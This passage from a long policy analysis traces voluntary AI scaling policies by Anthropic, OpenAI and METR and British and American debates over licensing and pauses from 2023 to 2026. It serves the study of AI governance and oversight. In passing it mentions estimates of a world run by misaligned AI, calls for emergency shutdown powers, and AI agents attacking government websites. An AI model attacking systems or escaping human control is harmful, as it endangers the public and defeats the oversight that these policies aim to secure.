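The exception also makes a voluntary policy depend on law. Suppose a developer finds that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon, so it pauses. Its closest rival is six months behind. If the rival has a similar policy, it will pause at the same limit, and the first developer will have lost only some of its lead. If the rival has no such policy, and no law requires it to pause, it will have an equally dangerous model in six months, and the first developer can argue that its own pause no longer prevents anything. A developer's pause may therefore last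 only until the least careful company at the frontier catches up.

The careful developer cannot fix this by improving its own policy, because the policy does not bind the rival. A law can, if it lets officials stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Registration or reporting would not be enough, since the rival could file its paperwork and continue, but it could help prevent misuse of the exception. METR left each developer to judge how dangerous its rivals were, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to judge them dangerous. Officials with a register of large training runs could at least tell whether a rival was close behind.

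Anthropic wrote a much narrower exception into version 1.0. The company could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic would first consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible, but the exception did not require it to have lobbied for regulation. A commercial rival with weak safeguards would not obviously have met the standard. Anthropic also refused to count other companies' language models as part of the existing risk when judging how much risk its own model added, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

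OpenAI's beta framework had no exception for rivals, but the company could amend its own rules, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added one. If another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm what the rival has done and conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. This is stricter than METR's exception in one respect, because METR would allow a developer to continue even when its scaling was unsafe. But OpenAI left out the part of METR's exception meant to end the race, a duty to press for regulation.

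In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, partly because competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company also urged federal action on training pauses when it delayed a model by six weeks that November.

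## Britain chooses voluntary policies over licences, 2023 to 2026

The British government decided against a new AI law six months before Anthropic published the first scaling policy. On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the Conservative science secretary, presented Parliament with the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. She proposed five principles for AI across the economy, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge a decision and get redress. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields. Donelan planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new legislation, so nobody would need a licence to train or release a model.

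Her main argument was that "rushing to legislate too early" could burden businesses. She also thought the risk depended on how people used a model, since a chatbot is much less dangerous when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice. The weakness in this argument was that a general-purpose model could be dangerous in ways that no British regulator had the job of checking before release, such as by helping someone make a pathogen. IBM made a similar case to the US Senate two months later, with the same weakness.

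Donelan did expect to pass one law eventually. It would have required regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, so it would have bound regulators and not developers. The government said it would drop even this if the principles turned out to work without it. Ministers were treating law as a fallback in case a voluntary arrangement failed. (Some of the businesses they consulted had the opposite worry, that the existing patchwork of rules left them unsure what the law required.)

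### Proposals for binding rules

In early June 2023, Labour, then in opposition, called the government's AI strategy "already out of date". Lucy Powell, the shadow culture secretary, wanted to require developers to get a government licence before working on advanced AI. She suggested that an arm's-length body could run the scheme, as happens with medicines and nuclear power, according to The Spectator's *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023).

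Medicines need approval before sale and nuclear reactors need it before construction, so her comparison did not make clear whether she meant a licence to deploy advanced AI or a licence to develop it. Her wording suggested a licence to develop, which would be stricter than the mainly deployment-based licence that Microsoft favoured that September. She made the proposal in interviews, without a draft bill or a definition of advanced AI. The Spectator criticised the proposal, arguing that the opposition should offer more than a claim that it would do the same job better.

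On 31 August, the House of Commons science committee asked for something much weaker. In an interim report on the governance of AI, it listed twelve challenges, from bias to existential risk, and urged the government to put a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in that November's King's Speech, which would list the laws planned for the coming session of Parliament. It argued mainly that November was probably the last chance to start a bill before a general election, and that by the time a new government had passed one, other countries would have adopted American or European rules. The government did not include the bill, which would have given legal force to the duty on regulators that Donelan had already described.

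The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, went further on frontier models. In July its *Regulating AI in the UK* pointed out that no regulator had a clear duty to apply the principles in some parts of the economy, such as recruitment. It recommended a statutory duty on regulators and mandatory reporting by developers of foundation models. In December the institute's *Safe before sale* drew on the American FDA's oversight of medical products and suggested approval gates at which developers would have to prove that their models were safe.

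Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill in November to create an AI Authority and require independent audits. The bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Of these proposals, only Powell's and the one in the Ada Lovelace Institute's December paper would clearly have let an official keep a frontier model off the market.

### Sunak's speech and the October guidance

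Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, gave the government's answer at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Britain's answer, he said, was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. But he also said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies building it, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He announced an AI Safety Institute, which would test models inside government. (The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.)

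Sunak's argument that the government knew too little to legislate is a good one against detailed safety standards, which officials in 2023 would probably have got wrong. It is much weaker against a duty to register large training runs or give testers access, because officials could have used such a duty to learn what they did not know. Guha and colleagues wanted the American government to start with incident reporting for roughly that reason. Four days after Sunak spoke, President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest models. Sunak's testers had expertise but no right to see a model, so they depended on companies to give them access.

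The day after the speech, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. This guidance had no legal force and covered nine areas of company practice, including security, red-teaming and the reporting of vulnerabilities. The first area was "responsible capability scaling", the government's term for what a scaling policy does. DSIT recommended that developers set thresholds, safeguards and conditions for a pause in advance, tell the government when a model crossed a threshold, and let outsiders verify that they were following their own policies.

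Officials took up an idea that already existed in the industry, as METR had said a regulator could. The department also added a role for the government, which Anthropic had mostly left out.

Donelan had asked the leading developers to publish their own policies in the same nine areas before the summit. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all did. Anthropic addressed the first area in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. It said it was "heartened" by the government's support for the idea and wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. It described its own policy as a set of protocols it was adopting "unilaterally", and repeated its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment when it could not meet its safety procedures. Anthropic hoped that competition would spread these policies in a "race to the top", and did not ask ministers in this answer to make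 them compulsory.

OpenAI told the government that it was still writing a Risk-Informed Development Policy, and in December it published its Preparedness Framework, which served the same purpose. It had avoided the word "scaling" because a model can become much more capable without becoming larger. The difference was mostly one of vocabulary, since Anthropic had said in a footnote that "scaling" included improvements from better algorithms. The other four companies had no published policy that matched levels of capability with safeguards. Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, and Meta in February 2025.

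### How Anthropic's policy measured up

Just before the summit, researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared the companies' answers with the guidance and ranked Anthropic best on responsible capability scaling. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, then examined Anthropic's policy in more detail. In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues started from the 27 practices DSIT listed under responsible capability scaling. They picked out eight that they thought any policy would need in order to reduce catastrophic risk substantially, and treated the two on risk thresholds as one.

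| What the guidance asked for | How Anthropic's policy did | What Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rigorous risk assessment | Well: it combined tests of present abilities with forecasts of future ones | Allowance for tests that understate what a model can do |
| Monitoring during development and after release | Fairly well in training, less well after release | People as well as software watching for misuse |
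| Specific risk thresholds | Poorly: experts could disagree about whether a model had crossed one | Numerical limits, set separately for each type of risk |
| Continuing only with safeguards in place | Well | More detail on safeguards against misuse |
| Telling the government when a model crosses a threshold | Barely at all | A notice to the authorities, perhaps at ASL-3 or ASL-4 |
| Preparing to pause | Well | The same commitment from other companies |
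| Outside verification | Late: Anthropic had suggested audits only for ASL-4 | Outside checks on both methods and results by ASL-3 |

The most ambitious suggestion concerned thresholds. Regulators of other dangerous industries sometimes limit "societal risk", the yearly chance of an accident that kills many people. For accidents with at least 1,000 deaths, Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite maximum levels from 1 in 10,000 a year down to 1 in 10 billion. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the loosest of these in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. Regulators usually set the level they regard as broadly acceptable at a hundredth of the maximum.

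Under Anthropic's tentative threshold, a model would reach ASL-4 when AI had become the main source of risk in a major area such as biological weapons. The IAPS researchers took this to mean that the risk from AI equalled the risk from everything else. They cited an estimate that the chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people, without AI, is above 1% a year. On that reading, a model could add a risk of nearly 1 in 100 a year before it counted as ASL-4, about a hundred times the loosest limit in the survey.

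A relative threshold also changes with the ordinary risk. If advances in biotechnology raised that risk to 10% a year, AI would have to add another 10% to trigger the same safeguards. A less scrupulous company could choose whichever estimate of the ordinary risk suited it.

The hundredfold gap probably exaggerates the problem. The safety executive's limit applies to the risk that remains once a plant has its safeguards, whereas an ASL threshold determines when a developer must add safeguards. Nobody can measure a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from an AI model that has never caused a catastrophe, and the researchers admit that such low probabilities are hard to estimate. They offered their numbers tentatively and thought a public body such as DSIT, or an industry body, should eventually set the thresholds. Their objection to relative thresholds is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the exact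 numbers.

The more serious omission for Sunak's purposes was any requirement to inform the government. Anthropic's policy mentioned consulting governments only in an extreme emergency, when the company might want to loosen its restrictions. Anthropic could have found that a model had reached ASL-3, followed its policy exactly, and released the model without telling a British official. If ministers hoped to learn from voluntary policies before writing a law, they most needed companies to report such findings to them.

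### A reason to wait, and preparation too

Ministers postponed a law for reasons other than companies' promises. Donelan had ruled out early legislation in March 2023, when no company had a scaling policy, and Sunak said in October that the government knew too little to legislate yet. His remark that developers should not be relied on to mark their own homework is hard to reconcile with a plan to leave safety to them.

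By early 2024 the government had made its decision on legislation depend partly on how well voluntary measures worked. In their February response to the consultation on the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers now accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once people understood the risks better. They also discussed binding rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. They would consider such rules only if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, a targeted remedy was available, existing legal powers could not deal with the risk, and they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively.

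The guidance and the institute gave officials experience they could later use to write and enforce a law. But under the February test, each company that published a plausible policy made a law harder to justify. The test did not specify how much evidence of failure would justify a law, or who would collect it. A company could withhold bad results, and the officials judging whether voluntary measures worked had no power to demand them.

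### From Seoul to the King's Speech

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the main American developers, Mistral of France, Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which the risk from a model became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

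This solved much of the problem of unequal rivals, because only a few companies had promised anything similar in 2023. Written policies became normal among frontier companies, as Anthropic had hoped. The Seoul commitments extended Britain's 2023 approach to more companies, but each company would still choose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and would still face no legal penalty for missing the deadline or breaking its promise.

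Labour had meanwhile been moving away from Powell's licensing proposal. Peter Kyle, the shadow technology secretary, said in February 2024 that the party would replace the voluntary testing agreement with a statutory one. Companies would have to tell the government when they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability and share their safety test results, but they would not need a licence. Labour's manifesto in June promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which could have meant either licensing or a reporting requirement.

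Labour won the election in July. In that month's King's Speech, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful models. Bond, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, quoted the phrase in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* and thought Labour's overall approach remained unclear. The government named no AI bill, gave no date for one, and put legislation off through 2025.

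### The argument in autumn 2026

More than two years after the manifesto, a Commons committee with a Labour chair found that the United Kingdom still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that a company will act when the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop deployment. The power to stop deployment is the closest of these to a licence, but it would not require every developer to apply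 for permission.

Pressure for a law had grown over the autumn. In September, peers asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). AI agents had also attacked government websites in several countries. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, replied at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

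This argument was weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told the website Tech Policy Press that the minister was "overstating the position under English law", as Breese reported. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from needing permission to train. It can also train abroad and sell the finished model in Britain. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

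Narayan was more open to legislation on 12 October. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he wrote that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" without relying on law alone. He recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because nobody could enforce them, until the government created an inspectorate of just four people in 1833. He took this to show that expert institutions matter as much as laws. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical specialists, but it has no equivalent of those inspectors' legal right to enter a mill.

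According to the statement, ministers had spent weeks talking to AI companies and the American government to "retain" the institute's access to models before release. Narayan announced that the institute's scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the companies could end the arrangement.

A week later the government sought some binding powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament and protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, an amendment tabled on 19 October would help officials find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them, and would be followed by consultation and secondary legislation.

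Critics thought it went much further. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the bill would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objected that Parliament would have perhaps one day to examine such broad powers. Even on this reading, the clause would be closer to a mandatory audit than to a licence, and how strict it was would depend on regulations that ministers had yet to write.

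Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a wider law on 6 December. He told the BBC that it was not as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, less than a week after the head of MI6 had called for such testing to become the norm. His main reason was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, according to Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Reynolds still preferred to leave oversight to each sector's regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), much as Donelan had in 2023.

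The fear of losing access has some basis, because Britain depends on American models. But figures that Elle Smith cites from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, suggest that regulation has had a limited effect so far. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, which has no frontier AI law, and 11% in the European Union, which has one. These figures count minor and major models equally, so missing a few releases could still matter a great deal. But a gap of four percentage points is weak evidence that developers would abandon the British market over a testing requirement.

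Officials worry that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if the government creates a regulator, Constantin reported, citing The Guardian. That access depends on voluntary cooperation and was supposed to give the government the knowledge to write good rules. Whatever ministers intended in 2023, the risk of losing it has become a reason not to legislate.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The government has not put forward a bill for frontier models. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the cyber bill on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) said the bill was still going through Parliament.

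## What the policies' authors said about regulation, autumn 2023

By February 2024, British ministers had made their decision on whether to legislate on frontier AI depend partly on whether voluntary measures worked. The people who designed and promoted those measures had explained through much of the previous autumn that they did not want them to replace law. Most of them supported regulation in general terms, but very few called for licensing.

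### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments coordinated by the White House. They promised to red-team new models with help from outside experts, guard unreleased weights against theft, reward people who report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to share information about risks, help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, study social harms, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

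The administration also wanted laws. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". In their own text, which OpenAI also published in *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies said they intended to keep the promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

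That makes the commitments a stopgap, and so a kind of complement to law. But the sentence sets no date and does not oblige companies to support the regulations that would replace their promises. Any rules on the same subjects, even weaker ones, would release the companies. If Congress never acted, the promises would stay in place indefinitely, and nobody could enforce them.

The commitments were also narrow. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The promise to red-team would not have covered Llama 2, which Meta had released three days earlier. The companies also did not promise to hold back a model that did badly. A developer could find a serious danger, publish what it responsibly could about it, and still release the model. The scaling policies of that autumn went further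 by saying when a company would stop.

Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said the commitments would "contribute specific and concrete practices" to policymakers' discussion of new laws. OpenAI also promised research that could inform regulation, such as ways to test for dangerous capabilities. It didn't repeat the support for licensing it had expressed to senators a month earlier. Microsoft had included its support for a licence in its own list of commitments two days before.

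Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The administration meant the commitments to address risks immediately, ahead of a longer effort to get laws through Congress, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*.

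Eight more companies, among them IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, joined the July commitments on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said the administration was preparing an executive order. Smith (2023) told senators the same day that the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework built on the commitments. President Biden signed the order seven weeks later. It was binding but required companies only to report.

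### How ARC Evals rewrote its page

ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, published its guide to scaling policies on 26 September and revised it on 26 October. Two forum posts, ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies* and *Responsible Scaling Practices*, preserve the original introduction in identical wording.

| Subject | Original, 26 September | Revision, 26 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much the policies would achieve | "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes | Much less risk than under "business as usual", but voluntary commitments would be "insufficient" |
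| People who want a moratorium and people who think worry is premature | The policies offer "a pragmatic middle ground" | The policies have "broad appeal" to both |
| What a policy tells outsiders | The developer "will in fact identify" when scaling is too dangerous | "Ideally", how likely the developer is to identify it |
| Law | The policies are a testbed for later regulation | The same, and ARC Evals does not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future" |

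METR explained the change in a footnote. Some readers had feared that the group would "be seen as saying that RSPs are a good substitute for regulation", or would seem to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate pause that the world could reliably achieve. METR added that its staff disagreed about both regulation and pauses.

The edit was more a clarification than a reversal. In both versions the group hoped that companies' experience would help "future evals-based regulatory regimes work well" ("evals" here are tests for dangerous capabilities). But the readers had good reason to complain. In September the group had offered its policies as a middle way between a moratorium and doing nothing yet, and had wanted them not to be "unduly burdensome". The introduction did not warn that voluntary policies would fall short, and a legislator looking for a reason to wait could easily have found one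 there.

The revision did not satisfy every objection. One commenter on the original thought the phrase "strong, practical, field-tested RSPs" was likely to give people a false sense of security, but METR kept it. Another comment was that a scaling policy might be sensible for a laboratory to adopt alone and still be an inadequate goal for the whole world.

METR also wrote in October that it had designed the policies for cautious laboratories rather than "for policymakers". Policymakers had already noticed them, and METR's first footnote cites discussions of responsible scaling by a California state senator and by Michelle Donelan, the British science secretary.

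### Christiano's argument

Two days before the edit, Paul Christiano, the Anthropic trustee who had helped to devise scaling policies, published his own view of how they relate to regulation. His argument went roughly like this:

1. Developers are not ready for very powerful AI. They don't understand it well enough to deploy superhuman systems without considerable risk, and their security is too weak even to train such systems safely. In 2023 the risk was still low enough that a company could defend continuing, if it had a good plan for noticing danger and reacting to it.
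2. Voluntary plans will not be enough. Some developers will not adopt one, oversight will probably be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than companies are likely to choose for themselves. A sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.
3. Scaling policies make good regulation more likely. They show officials what companies already do, which can inform a rule or justify it. They make it more respectable to say that AI may need serious precautions, and they build up procedures and experience that a regulator would need.
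4. His support depends on the third step. If he thought the policies made regulation harder, he would have "significant reservations" about them.

To his credit, Christiano said in the last step what would change his mind, which few advocates do. That step also makes his argument depend heavily on the third, for which he had modest evidence. He wrote that he was not an expert in policy. People with more expertise had broadly agreed with him in conversation, and he had mostly seen the policies discussed where the likely alternative was less action. He did not say what would show that the policies were making regulation harder.

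Because of his estimates of risk, he could not regard a scaling policy as a substitute for law. He thought a very good policy, implemented well, might cut the risk tenfold. That would be an enormous improvement, but he accepted that a company causing a 1% risk of human extinction could hardly call itself responsible. Someone more pessimistic might think the risk would stay above 10% even if every developer had a very good policy. He therefore doubted that "responsible scaling policy" was the right name.

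Christiano was more specific than most, suggesting that governments could require extra protective measures before anyone trained a model larger than existing ones, or limit how fast the effective compute behind frontier models grows. He thought a global, well-enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk further, but would have significant drawbacks and be hard to achieve. He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone. Chip production would continue, so developers might catch up quickly afterwards, and some development might move to countries with laxer rules.

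Although he was one of Anthropic's trustees, he also wanted "effective independent oversight" of changes to the company's policy.

### Karnofsky's argument and his interests

Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy had helped METR with the framing and language of its guide and spent several months trying to get companies to adopt scaling policies. He began his own post on the subject that autumn by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

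He wrote that the world would have paused if everyone had shared his views. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at 10% to 90% if developers built very advanced AI relatively soon and on the current path. He was much less sure about a partial pause. He thought an American law against training runs above the scale of the leading models would probably be good if it had broad public support, but that a pause based on executive orders, which the next president would probably overturn, would be bad.

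Scaling policies appealed to Karnofsky as a compromise, because even someone who thinks the danger is remote can agree that a company should stop if its model proves able to help make a biological weapon. He hoped that agreement on conditional pauses would make well-designed regulation easier to pass. He also thought the best regulation would be very hard to design, so it would help if companies made a first attempt and learned from its faults.

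Karnofsky addressed the main objection, that governments might decide scaling policies were enough and refrain from regulating, or might simply turn the companies' policies into law. He thought the risk was relatively low. If there was strong political support for rules stricter than companies wanted, he expected people to treat the companies' policies as a minimum. Without that support, he thought it would be a major gain for industry standards to include conditional pauses at all.

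This leaves out the case where legislators are undecided and the policies help them decide. A senator who is mildly worried about both AI and burdening American companies may find a published policy reassuring enough to spend the year on something else. Political support depends partly on what companies do, so an assessment of their policies' effect cannot treat it as fixed.

Karnofsky's financial interests are most relevant to his judgement that the risk was low, since Anthropic could gain if governments treated its policy as sufficient. But he also wrote that regulation would be necessary and "should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves", which isn't the advice of someone trying to keep governments away. He had no settled view on whether to campaign for any particular policy, though, and he worried that people might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition.

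### Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft

Anthropic did not say in version 1.0 of its policy whether it wanted a law. It wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of METR's framework and of "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the European Union and the United States. In its announcement, the company said it hoped the policy would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers", as well as to nonprofits and other companies.

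The announcement also compares the policy to the safety testing that the car and aviation industries do before a product goes on sale. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, whereas an aircraft maker needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. Anthropic's policy resembled the carmakers' arrangement, except that it had no federal standards to meet. Brad Smith of Microsoft had used the aviation comparison a week earlier to argue for licensing.

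Dario Amodei gave the clearest statement of Anthropic's position at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 November, when he said that scaling policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He did not want governments to copy Anthropic's policy into law, because it was a first attempt and probably wrong in many ways. Companies would refine the idea, he said, and governments would turn the best parts of each policy into "well-crafted testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight".

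A month later, Anthropic made a slightly weaker statement to the US Senate. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, called the policies a "prototype and test case for potential downstream regulation". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientist, was addressing a forum on catastrophic risk, which gave him a good opportunity to recommend a law. He offered to share what Anthropic learned but did not recommend one. "Potential" may only have been a polite way to acknowledge that senators would decide for themselves.

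OpenAI's statements about its own policy are more striking, because it had called for licensing in the spring and summer. On 26 October OpenAI (2023) told the British government that its planned Preparedness Framework would "complement and extend" the existing work of its own safety teams, but it took no position on regulation. Aleksander Mądry, who led the team responsible for the framework, took part in the same Senate forum as Kaplan. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) describes the framework but does not mention regulation or licensing.

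In the framework, published on 18 December, OpenAI again took no position on whether a law should follow. It promised to keep giving governments and outside researchers access for testing, encouraged other companies to adopt similar policies, and described the framework as one more way of meeting its July commitments. Those commitments were meant to last until regulation arrived, which links the framework indirectly to law, but OpenAI did not say whether a law would replace the framework or whether the framework would help to shape one.

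None of this shows that OpenAI had changed its mind. The British government had asked about company practices, the Senate forum was about risk, and companies don't usually campaign for legislation in their internal rules. But Microsoft answered the same British government questions on the same day, and in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) it volunteered support for a "globally coordinated licensing regime" covering the development and deployment of highly capable frontier models. OpenAI's response did not call for licensing, although the two companies ran a joint board that had to approve the release of their most capable models.

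### Regulation in general and licences in particular

Most of the statements from autumn 2023 left open whether officials should have the power to refuse a model. A person can sincerely support regulation without wanting officials to have that power.

| Who | What kind of law they supported | Would a developer need permission? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, July and October | A licensing regime for highly capable models | Yes |
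| Christiano, October | Extra safeguards before larger training runs, or limits on the growth of compute | Possibly; he did not say who would approve the safeguards |
| Karnofsky, autumn | Rules stricter than companies' own; probably a ban on runs above a threshold, if it had broad support | A ban would rule out the run altogether |
| METR, October | "Evals-based" rules, including standards, audits, regulation and perhaps treaties | Not specified |
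| Amodei, November | Testing and auditing regimes | Not specified |
| Kaplan, December | "Potential downstream regulation" | Not specified |
| OpenAI, October to December | None mentioned | Not specified |

METR used "evals-based rules" to mean a requirement that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, with restrictions on a model "when that's the only way to contain the risks". The phrase could cover a licensing system, in which an agency imposed those restrictions by refusing a licence. It could also cover a law that left the developer to run the tests, judge the results and apply any restrictions itself, with a fine if it turned out to have lied. Only the licensing system would stop a company that interpreted its results too generously.

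Amodei's phrase is also open to interpretation. In July he had told senators that models should have to pass safety tests before release. At Bletchley he mentioned tests, audits, accountability and oversight, but not that requirement. The speech was short and mostly about how Anthropic's policy worked, so the omission is weak evidence that he had softened his position. But a government could have set up annual audits, with no power over releases, and said with some justification that it was following Anthropic's recommendation.

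There are good reasons for this vagueness. METR and Karnofsky wanted people with very different estimates of the risk to agree on something, and a demand for licences would have driven many of them away. Researchers were still working out which tests were reliable, and an agency needs reliable tests before it can refuse a model fairly. But the vagueness also suited companies, because it let them favour regulation without supporting anything that could delay their next model.

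### The objection that policies displace law

Critics, including Woodrow Hartzog in his September testimony, feared that voluntary measures would take the pressure off legislators. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also said that the July commitments "could ease the pressure to assert top-down control" if companies kept them in good faith. The article was broadly favourable to the commitments but noted that they included no way to check whether companies were following them.

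A related worry was that legislators would pass rules that the companies had in effect written. One reader of Christiano's post called this regulatory capture. The reader objected that Anthropic had invented its own risk framework and ignored more comprehensive methods that already existed. If Anthropic then persuaded governments to enforce its framework, the reader argued, the public would have a false sense of safety.

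The companies expected to help write the rules. In its July commitments, Microsoft promised to help define security standards, including those for "any future licensing or regulatory regimes". Microsoft, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to work with the White House on a forum that would recommend standards for testing models. Some of the companies' involvement was unavoidable, since most of the people who knew how to test a frontier model worked for companies that built them.

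It matters whether officials treat a company's policy as the least they should require or as the most they can reasonably ask. METR expected outsiders to demand higher standards than developers had set for themselves. Britain's October guidance gives that view some support, because officials borrowed the idea of a scaling policy and added a duty to notify the government, which Anthropic's policy lacked. But the guidance had no legal force, so nobody had to dispute the addition.

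Defenders of the policies replied mainly that the alternative was less action. If Anthropic had published nothing in September 2023, Congress would probably not have passed a licensing law in October. An academic at Brown University, quoted in VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*, said of the July commitments that voluntary efforts show guardrails are not "the end of the world or even the end of innovation" and teach companies how to organise themselves to follow rules.

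The events of 2023 were too few to settle whether voluntary promises discourage regulation. Blumenthal and Hawley announced their licensing framework seven weeks after the White House commitments, and Biden signed his executive order six weeks after Anthropic adopted its policy. Early promises did not stop politicians from proposing binding rules or, in Biden's case, from imposing some. Congress passed no licensing law that year, but it had already failed to pass dozens of AI bills before any company had a scaling policy, so the policies aren't needed to explain its inaction.

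The critics had some evidence that more action was possible. One reader told Karnofsky that recent surveys showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. Another doubted that this support would last if a pause on hardware dismantled companies like Nvidia, causing job losses and a fall in the stock market. Surveys are also a poor guide to what Congress will pass. Neither side could show what legislators would have done without the policies, and Christiano's evidence came largely from conversations with people he knew.

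Voluntary policies can also displace legislation by taking up the time of people who might otherwise have worked on a bill. Amodei said at Bletchley that he had spent 10–20% of his time on Anthropic's policy for three months, and that a co-founder had spent half of theirs. But much of that work would also have been useful to a regulator.

How useful the policies were to regulators depends on whether the companies learned to write good ones. A later commenter on ARC Evals' original post concluded that nobody knew how to write one that was predictably neither far too aggressive nor very weak. If so, regulators had less to borrow than METR had hoped, although it was better to discover this from a voluntary policy than from a statute.

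## Two models tested against each 2023 proposal

In autumn 2023, most developers supported regulation without saying whether an official should be able to stop a particular model. The proposals and policies that existed by the end of that year are clearer on this point, at least for some models. Suppose a developer already sells a GPT-4-class model, Model A, and is about to train a larger one, Model B.

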